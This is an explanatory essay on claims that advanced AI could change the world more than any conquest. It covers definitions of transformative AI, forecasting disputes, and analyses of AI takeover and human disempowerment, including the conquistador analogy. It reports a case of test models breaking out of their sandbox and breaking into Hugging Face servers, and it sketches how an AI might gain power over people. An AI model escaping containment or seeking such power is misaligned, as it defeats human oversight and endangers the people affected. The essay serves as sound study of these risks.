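# Could advanced AI change the world more than any conquest or revolution? What the claim means and how to judge it

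## What is claimed about advanced AI, and who claims it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that people need their minds to do, such as answering questions, writing programs or proving theorems. Some researchers, company heads and politicians hold that advanced AI could change the world more than any conquest, political upheaval or technological revolution has. They do not all mean the same thing. The claim about size is that AI would change human life more than the industrial revolution did, regardless of who rules. The claim about control is that AI could give its holder, or itself, fuller power over the world than any conqueror has had. People who make either claim often add a claim about permanence, that nobody could undo what AI had done, whereas every past empire ended.

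The leading AI systems at the end of 2026 are large language models, programs that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta train on huge amounts of text and then train further to carry out tasks. They converse in ordinary language, and many also work as agents, planning and carrying out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, was 167 years old, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. By June Claude was already responsible for more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its codebase, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future*. Agents can also go badly wrong. 钟言 (2026) described a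 case from July in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Chinese party journal *Qiushi*. OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills with some safety limits lowered. The models broke out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for material about the test.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the term for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, while stricter definitions require AI to perform every intellectual task that a human can. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Today's models arguably already meet the looser definition of AGI. They do not meet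 Bostrom's definition, because they beat the best humans in some fields but trail ordinary people in others.

### A short history of the idea

Fisher and Severini identified a forerunner, the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

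The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its modern form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century.

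Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, named this idea the singularity. In a 1983 magazine column, the earliest use recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", beyond which nobody could understand the world. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the change with the rise of human life on Earth and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that no government could prevent it, because whoever held back would leave the economic and military advantage to someone else.

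Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider public, with a long analysis of how a superintelligent agent might arise and threaten humanity. For dates he relied on surveys of experts, which pointed to human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini doubt these surveys because, in one of them, only 31% of the people approached replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 lay introduction that draws on Bostrom's book, uses lions to illustrate why intelligence should bring power. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than humans, yet humans keep them in zoos. A superintelligence would start with all of human technology and society to work on, unlike a lone human dropped among lions with no tools, who would die.

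Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, focused on AI's effects rather than its intelligence. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and estimated at least a 10% chance of it within twenty years. He acknowledged that he could show readers little evidence for this estimate, which came largely from undocumented conversations. Many of these were with three junior researchers who were also his friends, including Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic.

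The predicted dates have a poor record so far. Adams and Good were wrong, Vinge's deadline is four years away, and Karnofsky's period runs to 2036. A missed date is stronger evidence against the forecaster's timing than against the mechanism he described, but repeated misses are some reason to doubt the mechanism too.

### Takeover and transformation

A world takeover, in which one person, group, state or AI system gains control over all or nearly all of humanity, has never happened. Transformations, which change how people work, eat, travel and die, have happened at least twice, if Karnofsky is right to single out the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

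Conquest and transformation can each happen without the other. After a new king conquered their valley, a farming family might pay taxes to a different collector but go on sowing the same fields with the same tools. The industrial revolution moved millions of people from fields into factories and towns, and no conqueror planned or led it. It did arm the empires of the countries that industrialised first, so a transformation can make conquest easier, but none of those empires ruled the whole world.

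Economic growth and political power could also change separately with AI. If dozens of companies and countries held AI of roughly equal ability and used it for most of the world's research and labour, gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, might grow many times faster than it does now without any government gaining power over another country. If instead one government used AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons and took command of all the others, while most people kept their jobs and habits, it would be the largest change of power in history but would hardly affect growth figures. Karnofsky saw this difficulty. He listed surveillance among the possible routes to transformative AI, but thought that a great leap in surveillance might or might not count, depending on how things played out.

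Writers on advanced AI often fail to separate how large the change would be from whether anyone would control it. Vinge moved within a few lines from progress much faster than any before it to a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He may have been right about both, but he needed a separate argument for each. Fast growth in gross world product would support the claim about size but would not show who, if anyone, was in charge.

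### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, examined the dispute over whether AGI would transform society, leaving aside whether the change would be good or bad. They concluded that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about history and how technologies develop. They call the sides transformationalists and skeptics, and divide each by how certain its members think they can be.

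Strong transformationalists, including Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, hold that the transformation is inevitable. Kurzweil concedes that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, along an S-shaped curve, but argues that each new technology builds on the last and climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He extends the exponential curve back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Fisher and Severini also place Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this group. In 2021 he described the coming future as "unstoppable". Weak transformationalists think the change is likely but don't claim it is inevitable. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that it depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible, and that nobody can guarantee either in advance.

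Weak skeptics are willing to forecast the distant future but predict a different course. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, holds that everything subject to competition meets natural limits, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for endless exponential growth. Modis's own S-curve forecasts have sometimes been wrong. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast that far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years for this reason, and the philosopher Margaret Boden thought the obstacles facing current research were a better subject than the distant future.

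Beneath these positions Fisher and Severini find three questions that everyone in the dispute has to answer, if only by assumption.

The first question is whether non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether people could recognise it. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn doubted that it is possible, arguing that intelligence may depend on features peculiar to living things. Bostrom noted that if it is possible, machines would have an advantage, because transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. The answer matters little to the claim about how much AI could change the world, because a machine that cured diseases or ran factories without "real" intelligence would change human life just as much.

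Forecasters also differ in how much history they use and how far ahead they look. Kurzweil draws a trend from billions of years of history and extends it by decades, while most economists use a few decades of data and look ahead only a few years. A longer record can include events as rare as the industrial revolution, but there is no settled method for choosing which events to include in the trend. Forecasters who use only recent decades have better data, but with this approach they would have missed the industrial revolution until it was well under way.

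The last question is what course technology takes. Fisher and Severini compare the growth of innovations (I) with the growth of bottlenecks (B), the obstacles that hold up progress until somebody finds a way past them. If bottlenecks grow faster (B > I), each advance is harder than the one before and progress stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate (B = I), progress continues at a steady rate. Each advance makes the next one easier only if innovations grow faster (B < I), which is what Good and Kurzweil expected.

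Fisher and Severini conclude from this that the strong transformationalist has the heavier burden of argument. Such a person must show, and be certain, that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the patterns of the past hold over the long term, and that progress will stay exponential. Someone who thinks each of these claims is 80% likely, and treats them as independent, should think it only about 51% likely that all three are true.

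This is a good argument against inevitability but a much weaker one against taking the claim seriously, because a 51% chance would be alarming, and so would 10%. It also applies better to Kurzweil than to Karnofsky. AI could match the industrial revolution without any law of endless exponential growth, by speeding up a few important sciences for a few decades and then levelling off. Fisher and Severini accept that the weaker form of the position is defensible. They worry that the strong form can fulfil itself, because states and companies that believe AGI is inevitable will race to have it first, and that race may make it inevitable.

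### The dispute in the autumn of 2026

People inside the companies have since voiced that worry too. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, responded to the Riemann proof by writing that "superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg reports that he expected AI models to become able to automate all of AI research, and found it hard to imagine that humanity could keep control of AI that improves itself without any constraint. His claim is about control, which could pass to the AI itself. Yet Wang also called the industry's belief that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy thinking". His employer, Mark Zuckerberg, had taken a different emphasis in an August essay, which Giella (2026) describes in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Zuckerberg ranked superintelligence among the most important technologies in history, complained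 that other developers' talk was full of doom, and proposed to give everyone superintelligence so that power would not be concentrated among a few people.

Altman, too, no longer writes as though AI progress were unstoppable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and his co-authors called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On the same day, Amodei asked for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei also announced that Anthropic would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

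The people who issue such warnings sell the product, so a warning that it may soon outgrow human control is also a boast about how powerful it is. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some of them of wanting rules that would shut out new competitors. Because a delay costs money, Amodei's announcement is better evidence of sincerity than an essay alone, but sincere people in the industry can still be wrong about where it is heading.

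American politicians have acted on the warnings regardless. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded to Wang by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Giella, a Democrat and a Republican have jointly proposed a law that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems in an emergency.

In China, the warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide, 青原 (2026) wrote on 16 November that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the China specialist Matt Sheehan judged that no outlet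 with that much authority had used stronger language on the subject. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown. The warning takes up one sentence, after others on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

Critics dispute both what AI can do and the story told about its future. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered the November warnings by pointing out that self-driving cars and robots still fail at many routine tasks that people, even children, can manage. He concluded that current systems remain well short of general intelligence. He has also said, as 钟言 reports, that people who expect AI to take over the world are largely projecting human behaviour onto machines. Better robots would answer his first point but not his second, which concerns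 what a capable machine would try to do. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to the story that technology leaders tell, in which a godlike AI is bound to come and only they can keep humanity safe from it. Wang now shares at least his objection to the claim that such an AI is bound to come.

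## How to state the claim so that it can be tested

Wang's response to the Riemann proof, "superintelligence is arriving", gives no date and no way to tell when superintelligence has arrived. Someone could repeat it in 2040, even if little had changed, and nobody could prove them wrong. Many claims about how much AI will change the world have this fault, and two people can argue about such a claim for years without noticing that they have different events in mind.

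### Size, control and permanence

Any one of the claims about size, control and permanence could be true while the other two were false.

Economic growth could soar without anyone controlling the world, and one government could rule the world while daily life stayed much the same. Either outcome could be temporary. If AI made the world twenty times richer, but a war fifty years later destroyed the chip factories and most of the new wealth, the claim about size would have been true and the claim about permanence false. A general who used AI-guided drones to make every government obey him could still lose power if his officers turned on him.

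A change can also be permanent without being large or putting anyone in charge. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, patented for typewriters in 1878. Many people think its layout is poor, but so many habits and products depend on it that it is very unlikely to change. AI could leave behind something similar, such as a clumsy file format that every office in the world kept using for centuries.

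Some writers keep these matters separate, and others combine them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the prospect of a century's progress in a decade in one chapter, and separately lists AI takeover, the concentration of power and the lock-in of values as challenges that such progress might bring. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that combines a claim about control with a claim about permanence. According to this school, if someone switched on a superintelligence before solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, people could never regain control of it or change its goals. If an AI system escaped its developers' control for a week before they shut it down, that would be evidence for the claim about control but not for the claim about permanence.

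### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky gave two definitions of transformative AI in 2016. The rough one, his comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, left a great deal to the reader's judgement, as he acknowledged. So he added a more detailed one, which AI satisfies if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists have to do in developing some other technology, without human help, and people eventually credit that technology with being the main driver of a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
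- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its total wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of a change on that scale.

Only the condition about jobs and wages can be checked without waiting for historians, because it specifies a quantity, a cost and a base year. The base year matters because people find new work when machines take over the old. If the test used current jobs instead, it would keep getting harder to meet as new jobs appeared. Jobs and wages could still give different answers. An AI that did all office work but no physical work might pass on wages and fail on jobs, since an office worker in a rich country earns many times what a farm labourer in a poor one does.

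However, AI could meet this condition without having any effect on the world. It would count even if no firm bought it or every parliament banned it. Karnofsky thought that AI with such broad abilities would probably transform the economy, but he conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other and that even the detailed one is "far from precise". His other two conditions do require a real effect, but they are difficult to judge because somebody has to decide, perhaps decades later, what the main driver was.

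Luke Muehlhauser, who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, found that most people who came across the rough definition misunderstood it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, he blames this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually means something much smaller. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. A consultant who calls AI the next electricity is therefore making a far more modest claim than Karnofsky, even if both use the word "transformative".

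Economists have since given the term another meaning. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) define transformative AI as a set of algorithms with which machines could do every economically valuable task better than people, and which would therefore automate all human labour "if implemented". This definition requires much more ability than Karnofsky's, which required only about half of paid work, but it doesn't require the AI to have any effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledges that the exact definition "may be somewhat fuzzy". Someone who expects transformative AI in 2035 in Karnofsky's sense and someone who expects it in 2060 in the economists' sense may agree about everything that will happen in between.

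### Three levels of transformation

To remove this kind of confusion, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who work on technology forecasting and AI policy, proposed three levels instead of one. An earlier definition covered AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and they asked what would count as radical. They also thought Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution left it unclear what a comparable change would look like.

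| Level | What the AI has the potential to bring about | Past examples |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one area such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in most important parts of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Change that is just as broad, and extreme enough to alter measures of human progress and well-being radically or to reverse trends that people had thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

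It is the top level, and not the middle one, that matches Karnofsky's transformative AI.

We can classify a technology by how reversible, broad and extreme its effects are. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available after it happens. Trying to do without electricity now would probably kill a great many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Breadth is the number of different parts of life that a change reaches. Electricity had broader effects than nuclear weapons, which altered war and diplomacy but not how people cook or travel. Extremity is the size of the change for its time. Electricity reached nearly every part of life, but by itself it did not change the long-run trends in health, income and energy use the way the industrial revolution did.

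Breadth and extremity are useful for stating the claim about size. Irreversibility is harder to use. It is required at every level, so an AI boom as large as the industrial revolution would not count as transformative at all if it collapsed after fifty years. It is also easy to confuse with the permanence of somebody's rule. The Soviet government brought electricity to much of Russia, and the electricity outlasted the government. If AI became as hard to remove as electricity, that would be little evidence that whoever controlled it could stay in power.

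The levels also have no separate category for control. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put AI surveillance and swarms of armed drones at the lowest level, as technologies that might irreversibly change policing or war. They admit that surveillance could matter far more if it led to robust authoritarian rule. A worldwide dictatorship would not be a narrow change, even if it began with a single application.

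But the main weakness is the word "potential". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by what an AI technology could bring about, because nobody can be certain in advance what it will bring about. This is useful in practice because a government that waits for the effects before it classifies the technology will be late in preparing for them. It also makes the classification very hard to refute. Suppose a company announced radically transformative AI in 2027 and life in 2047 was much the same as before. The company could say that the potential was real and that cautious firms and bad laws had kept it from being realized. It might be right, but nobody would have learned whether AI changes the world.

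The claim can be tested if it is split into two statements, one about what AI can do and another about what has happened because of it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, distinguish three things: technical capability, deployment in real work, and the transformation of society. They find that much of the apparent disagreement about AI comes from people forecasting different ones. Technical capability can come long before the transformation of society. *The Economics of p(doom)* mentions prominent voices who argue that AGI is already here, and adds that its transformative effects on the economy are yet to come.

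### Power to do things and power over people

Claims about control often depend on the assumption that if AI systems gain power, people must lose it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales concluded that this assumption does not hold as stated.

"Power" here can mean power to do things, which is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, or power over people, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cured cancer would grow rich and be able to do more, and the patients would be able to do more too, so one person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing any. But if one party has illegitimate power over another, the other has lost something by definition. Bales does not apply this to cases like a good basketball coach, who directs the players with their consent and for their benefit.

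The simple argument that people will lose power as AI systems gain it uses "power" in two senses, so its conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is that AI systems will gain power to do things, because money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. The second is that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, which is true only of power over people.

Bales then asks what would repair the argument, and distinguishes three kinds of loss. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build decent lives, with food, shelter and friendships. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over civilisation's direction. These losses can occur separately. For example, if AI systems left people the Earth and settled the rest of the galaxy themselves, people might live very well but have no influence over most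 of what civilisation did.

AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from switching the systems off. For this to happen, the systems would have to be strong enough to control people but not so strong that they had no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and is unsure whether it exists. The systems would also have to find force more effective than trade. Nations often prefer trade because war harms even the winner, and an AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation from people backed by other AI systems.

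People could also lose out without anyone ruling them, if AI systems took the land, energy and materials that people need. Whether the systems would do so depends largely on their goals. A program whose goal is to give good advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for the world's resources, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, might never stop acquiring them.

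Bales ends with ten claims relevant to the question, including that some AI systems will have far-reaching goals of this kind, that people will fail to control those goals, and that people will voluntarily give these systems a great deal of power. People could lose power even if some of the ten claims are false, but the case for a radical loss is strongest if we assume very strong versions of them. Bales considers the existing arguments for those versions speculative. He grants that the case is relatively strong if the assumptions made by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent writer on the dangers of AI, are correct.

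His analysis covers AI systems that seize power for themselves, not people who use AI to do so. The argument about people needs fewer steps. A would-be dictator already wants power over others, so nobody has to show that this desire would arise from some other goal. Someone making the argument would still have to show that AI would be enough to gain that power.

### What a precise claim has to settle

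To be testable, the claim must specify what to measure, how large the change must be, when it must happen by, what to compare it with, which systems must have caused it, and how likely the change is.

The choice of measure can decide the answer. Muehlhauser used six: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, the capacity to make war, and the share of people living in a democracy. He chose them partly because scholars have decent estimates of them going back thousands of years. The less obvious ones are meant to capture people's ability to live as they wish. His example is that power tools make it easier to build a house, but only if someone has invented them, the builder has energy to run them, and nobody stops the builder. He expected others to dispute the list. AI could greatly raise income and energy use while democracy disappeared, and whether that counted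 as the largest change in history or as a mixed record would depend on how one weighed the six measures.

"Enormously" then has to be replaced with a number. For economic growth, a common choice is 30% a year, the threshold for what economists call explosive growth.

A forecast date is useful only if it is clear which event it refers to. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The answers are 69 years apart, although most readers would think the two events sound nearly the same. Asking about the same event in different ways can move the answers by another ten to fifteen years. It also matters whether the date is for the AI or for its effects. Karnofsky's forecast for 2036 was about the development of transformative AI, and Muehlhauser notes that its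 effects might not have been realised by then.

A comparison needs a baseline and a period of time. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years without AI, so a doubling by 2061 would not show that AI had sped up growth. The industrial revolution took about a century in Britain, so comparing all of it with the first ten years of AI would be unfair. One could instead compare the total change after a century, or the speed of change in the fastest decade of each. These measures could give different answers, because AI might bring faster change but less of it in total.

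It is hard to name the cause of such a large change, even in the past. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no consensus that any single technology had ever brought about change on the scale of the industrial revolution by itself. Historians disagree even about the steam engine, and such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies together with other developments in society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI may be a kind of exception, since it is an underlying method that can produce a whole cluster of technologies. If so, a forecaster should say whether a robot, a new drug and a cheaper solar panel all count as effects of AI when AI helped to design them. The forecaster should also say whether the claim concerns the systems of 2026 or systems nobody has built yet.

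If 2036 passes without transformative AI, that will not refute Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance, because an event with a 10% chance will most likely not happen. A single probability forecast can only be judged together with many others by the same person, or by signs along the way. Sarma and colleagues suggest some signs that should make people who expect slow progress reconsider, such as AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

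Stating the claim this precisely would mean that people were at least disagreeing about the same thing, though it would not end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### "Something approaching absolute power"

Shane Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind and, as TIME reports, became chief AGI scientist when it merged with another Google laboratory. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him from interviews as believing that superintelligent AI will be "something approaching absolute power". It gives the phrase without its context, so what follows is one possible meaning, which may not be the one Legg intended.

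The phrase leaves open whether the power is to do things or over people, and whether the AI or its owner would have it. "Approaching" could mean half of the way or nearly all of it. Here are three sentences that somebody could check:

1. By the end of 2050, gross world product will have grown by more than 30% a year for five years in a row, and AI systems will be doing most of the tasks that people were paid to do in 2025.
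2. By the end of 2050, one person, government, company or AI system will be giving orders that the governments of at least 95% of the world's people obey, including orders to disarm, and will be using AI to enforce them.
3. If anyone or anything gains such control, no revolt, war, election or shutdown will end it within the following hundred years.

The sentence about growth expresses the claim about size. Five such years would multiply the world's output by more than 3.7. AI that could do the work but sat unused would not make the sentence true, so it avoids the problem with "potential". However, it covers only one kind of change. If AI doubled the human lifespan while growth stayed slow, the sentence would be false, so a person who cared more about health than output would need a different one.

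The sentence about orders states the claim about control, and it covers only power that somebody uses. Bales points out that someone can hold illegitimate power without using it. If an AI company could overrule every government but never did, the sentence would be false, though others would have good reason to worry. The sentence refers to orders and obedience because nobody could observe such an ability with confidence until the company used it.

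Permanence is the hardest to test because nobody can watch forever. A regime's fall within a hundred years would prove that it was not permanent, but a regime that survived that long could still fall later, as several empires did.

Each sentence now needs a probability. Suppose someone gives 30% to the sentence about growth, 4% to the one about control, and 50% to the one about permanence if control comes about. That person thinks permanent control of the world has a 2% chance (4% × 50%), one-fifteenth of the chance they give explosive growth. They could still sincerely say that AI might become "something approaching absolute power", and a listener would not know which of these chances they meant.

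In this way, someone can prove a weak claim and conclude a strong one. They might reason that AI has settled a problem that defeated mathematicians for 167 years, so it is overtaking human intelligence, and so it will have something close to absolute power. The proof is strong evidence of AI's mathematical ability, some evidence that AI will be able to do other difficult intellectual work, and hardly any evidence that it will be able to look after a patient or lay a drain. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) notes that researchers who study AI tests have warned that people can use good scores to support claims about abilities or effects that the tasks do not justify. Economic effects can also lag far behind abilities. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes impressive growth in what AI can do, but calls its economic effects so far disappointing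 outside a few uses such as coding and telemarketing.

So the argument does not yet support the claim about growth, let alone the one about control. Supporting the claim about control would require showing that one party could pull ahead of all the others, that its lead would give it a military as well as an economic advantage, and that the rest of the world could not combine to stop it. The phrase "absolute power" hides these missing steps because it can describe either a machine that can solve any problem or a ruler whom everyone obeys.

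Skeptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. A critic who shows that no AI could keep eight billion people under its control for a century has refuted a very strong claim about control and permanence, but has not shown that AI will leave the economy much as it is or that most people will still have their jobs in 2050.

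## What past conquests and revolutions changed

No conqueror has ever ruled even half the world. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera 1997), which measured large states on historical maps, estimates that the British Empire covered 35.5 million square kilometres in 1920, about 27% of the world's land outside Antarctica. About 412 million people, 23% of humanity, lived in the empire in 1913. The Mongol Empire reached 24 million square kilometres in 1309, or 18% of the land. Qing China covered less land than either empire but had a larger share of the world's people, about 37% in 1800.

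Measuring an empire by its area also exaggerates how firmly it ruled. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) note in *The Last Rider Empires (1200 to 1800)* that much of the Mongol Empire was sparsely populated land that the Mongols controlled only loosely and collected tribute from.

Neither the Mongol nor the British Empire stayed large for long. The Mongol Empire split up in 1310, the year after its peak, and the largest successor state kept less than half of the land. The British Empire shrank from 34.5 million square kilometres in 1936 to 9.5 million in 1950. Taagepera measures how long a large state lasts by the time it spends above half of its stable maximum size. By that measure, the Mongol Empire lasted about 85 years and the British Empire about a century. The median for 78 large states that had already declined was 130 years, with no upward or downward trend over five thousand years. States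 that expanded slowly tended to last slightly longer.

An ordinary world takeover, meaning one carried out by human armies and officials, is therefore an extrapolation from partial cases. Taagepera made such an extrapolation with a number that shows how divided the world is:

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

Here A is the world's total land area and Aᵢ is the area of each state. N would be 4 if four equal states shared all the land, and 1 if a single state held it all. N fell from perhaps a million before the first kingdoms to 9 at the height of the British Empire, then rose to 24 by 1995. The curve that best fits all the data reaches 1 around the year 3800. Taagepera thought it highly unlikely that a world state would appear, even briefly, within the next six centuries. He also warned that extrapolation is not prediction, and the actual values differ from the curve by up to a factor of ten. Past empires often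 grew by absorbing steppe, desert and tundra, but states have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica, so an empire could set a new size record only by taking land from other states.

American power since 1945 has fallen well short of a world takeover, because the United States could not give orders to Moscow or Beijing. Some historians argue that it has nonetheless dominated the world, without governing it, since 1945 or 1991.

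### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque

Small forces have sometimes conquered states thousands of times their size. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), then at the research group AI Impacts, described three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. He warned that he was not a historian.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He marched to its capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. His expedition was illegal, and when a Spanish force twice as large came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose up and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city that resented Aztec power, while smallpox spread through the region. In May 1521 he attacked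 the capital again with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors, and the city fell that August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor to a meeting, killed the emperor's retinue and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through him for months, then killed him and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements before his rebellion faded. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not gain complete control until 1572.

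In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. He did not try to conquer the empires inland. By 1513 he had largely carried out the plan, taking Goa, Malacca and other places, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo used the conquistadors to argue that an AI starting out in one laboratory would not need godlike technology to overpower everyone else. The conquistadors had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled constantly. Their steel, horses and guns helped, but the guns were slow and men in armour could still be killed. He doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have taken Mexico, and guessed that the Spaniards succeeded because they also had experience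 of conquest. Pizarro, for example, could copy what Cortés had done.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey. A conqueror grows stronger by winning a small fight, gaining allies and using them in the next fight. On this view, a small force can start out weaker than the whole empire and still conquer it, but it must be able to win the first fight and attract allies.

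### How much disease and allies explain

Matthew Barnett, a critic whom Kokotajlo credits, objected that Old World diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which set off the civil war. By some estimates the disease killed more than half of the population within a few years. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had some immunity to the same diseases and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

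Kokotajlo replied that plague and civil war played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that even if disease had destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, an invader who had seemed to beat a power 10,000 times his size would still have beaten one 1,000 times his size. Barnett thought this arithmetic misleading, because a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, and therefore far more than 90% of its power. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

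The events in Mexico support each of them in part. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan and captured the emperor before the epidemic, so disease cannot explain that success. But the Aztecs then drove him out, and he took the city only after smallpox had struck it.

Local allies weaken the comparison further. About 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, as Kokotajlo himself said in the discussion after his talk. The final battle was therefore between two large armies, one of which had Spanish leaders and weapons. Kokotajlo can answer that winning over those allies was how Cortés conquered, and that the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled allies and enemies alike. Still, the allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and an invader without such quarrels to exploit would have had a much harder task.

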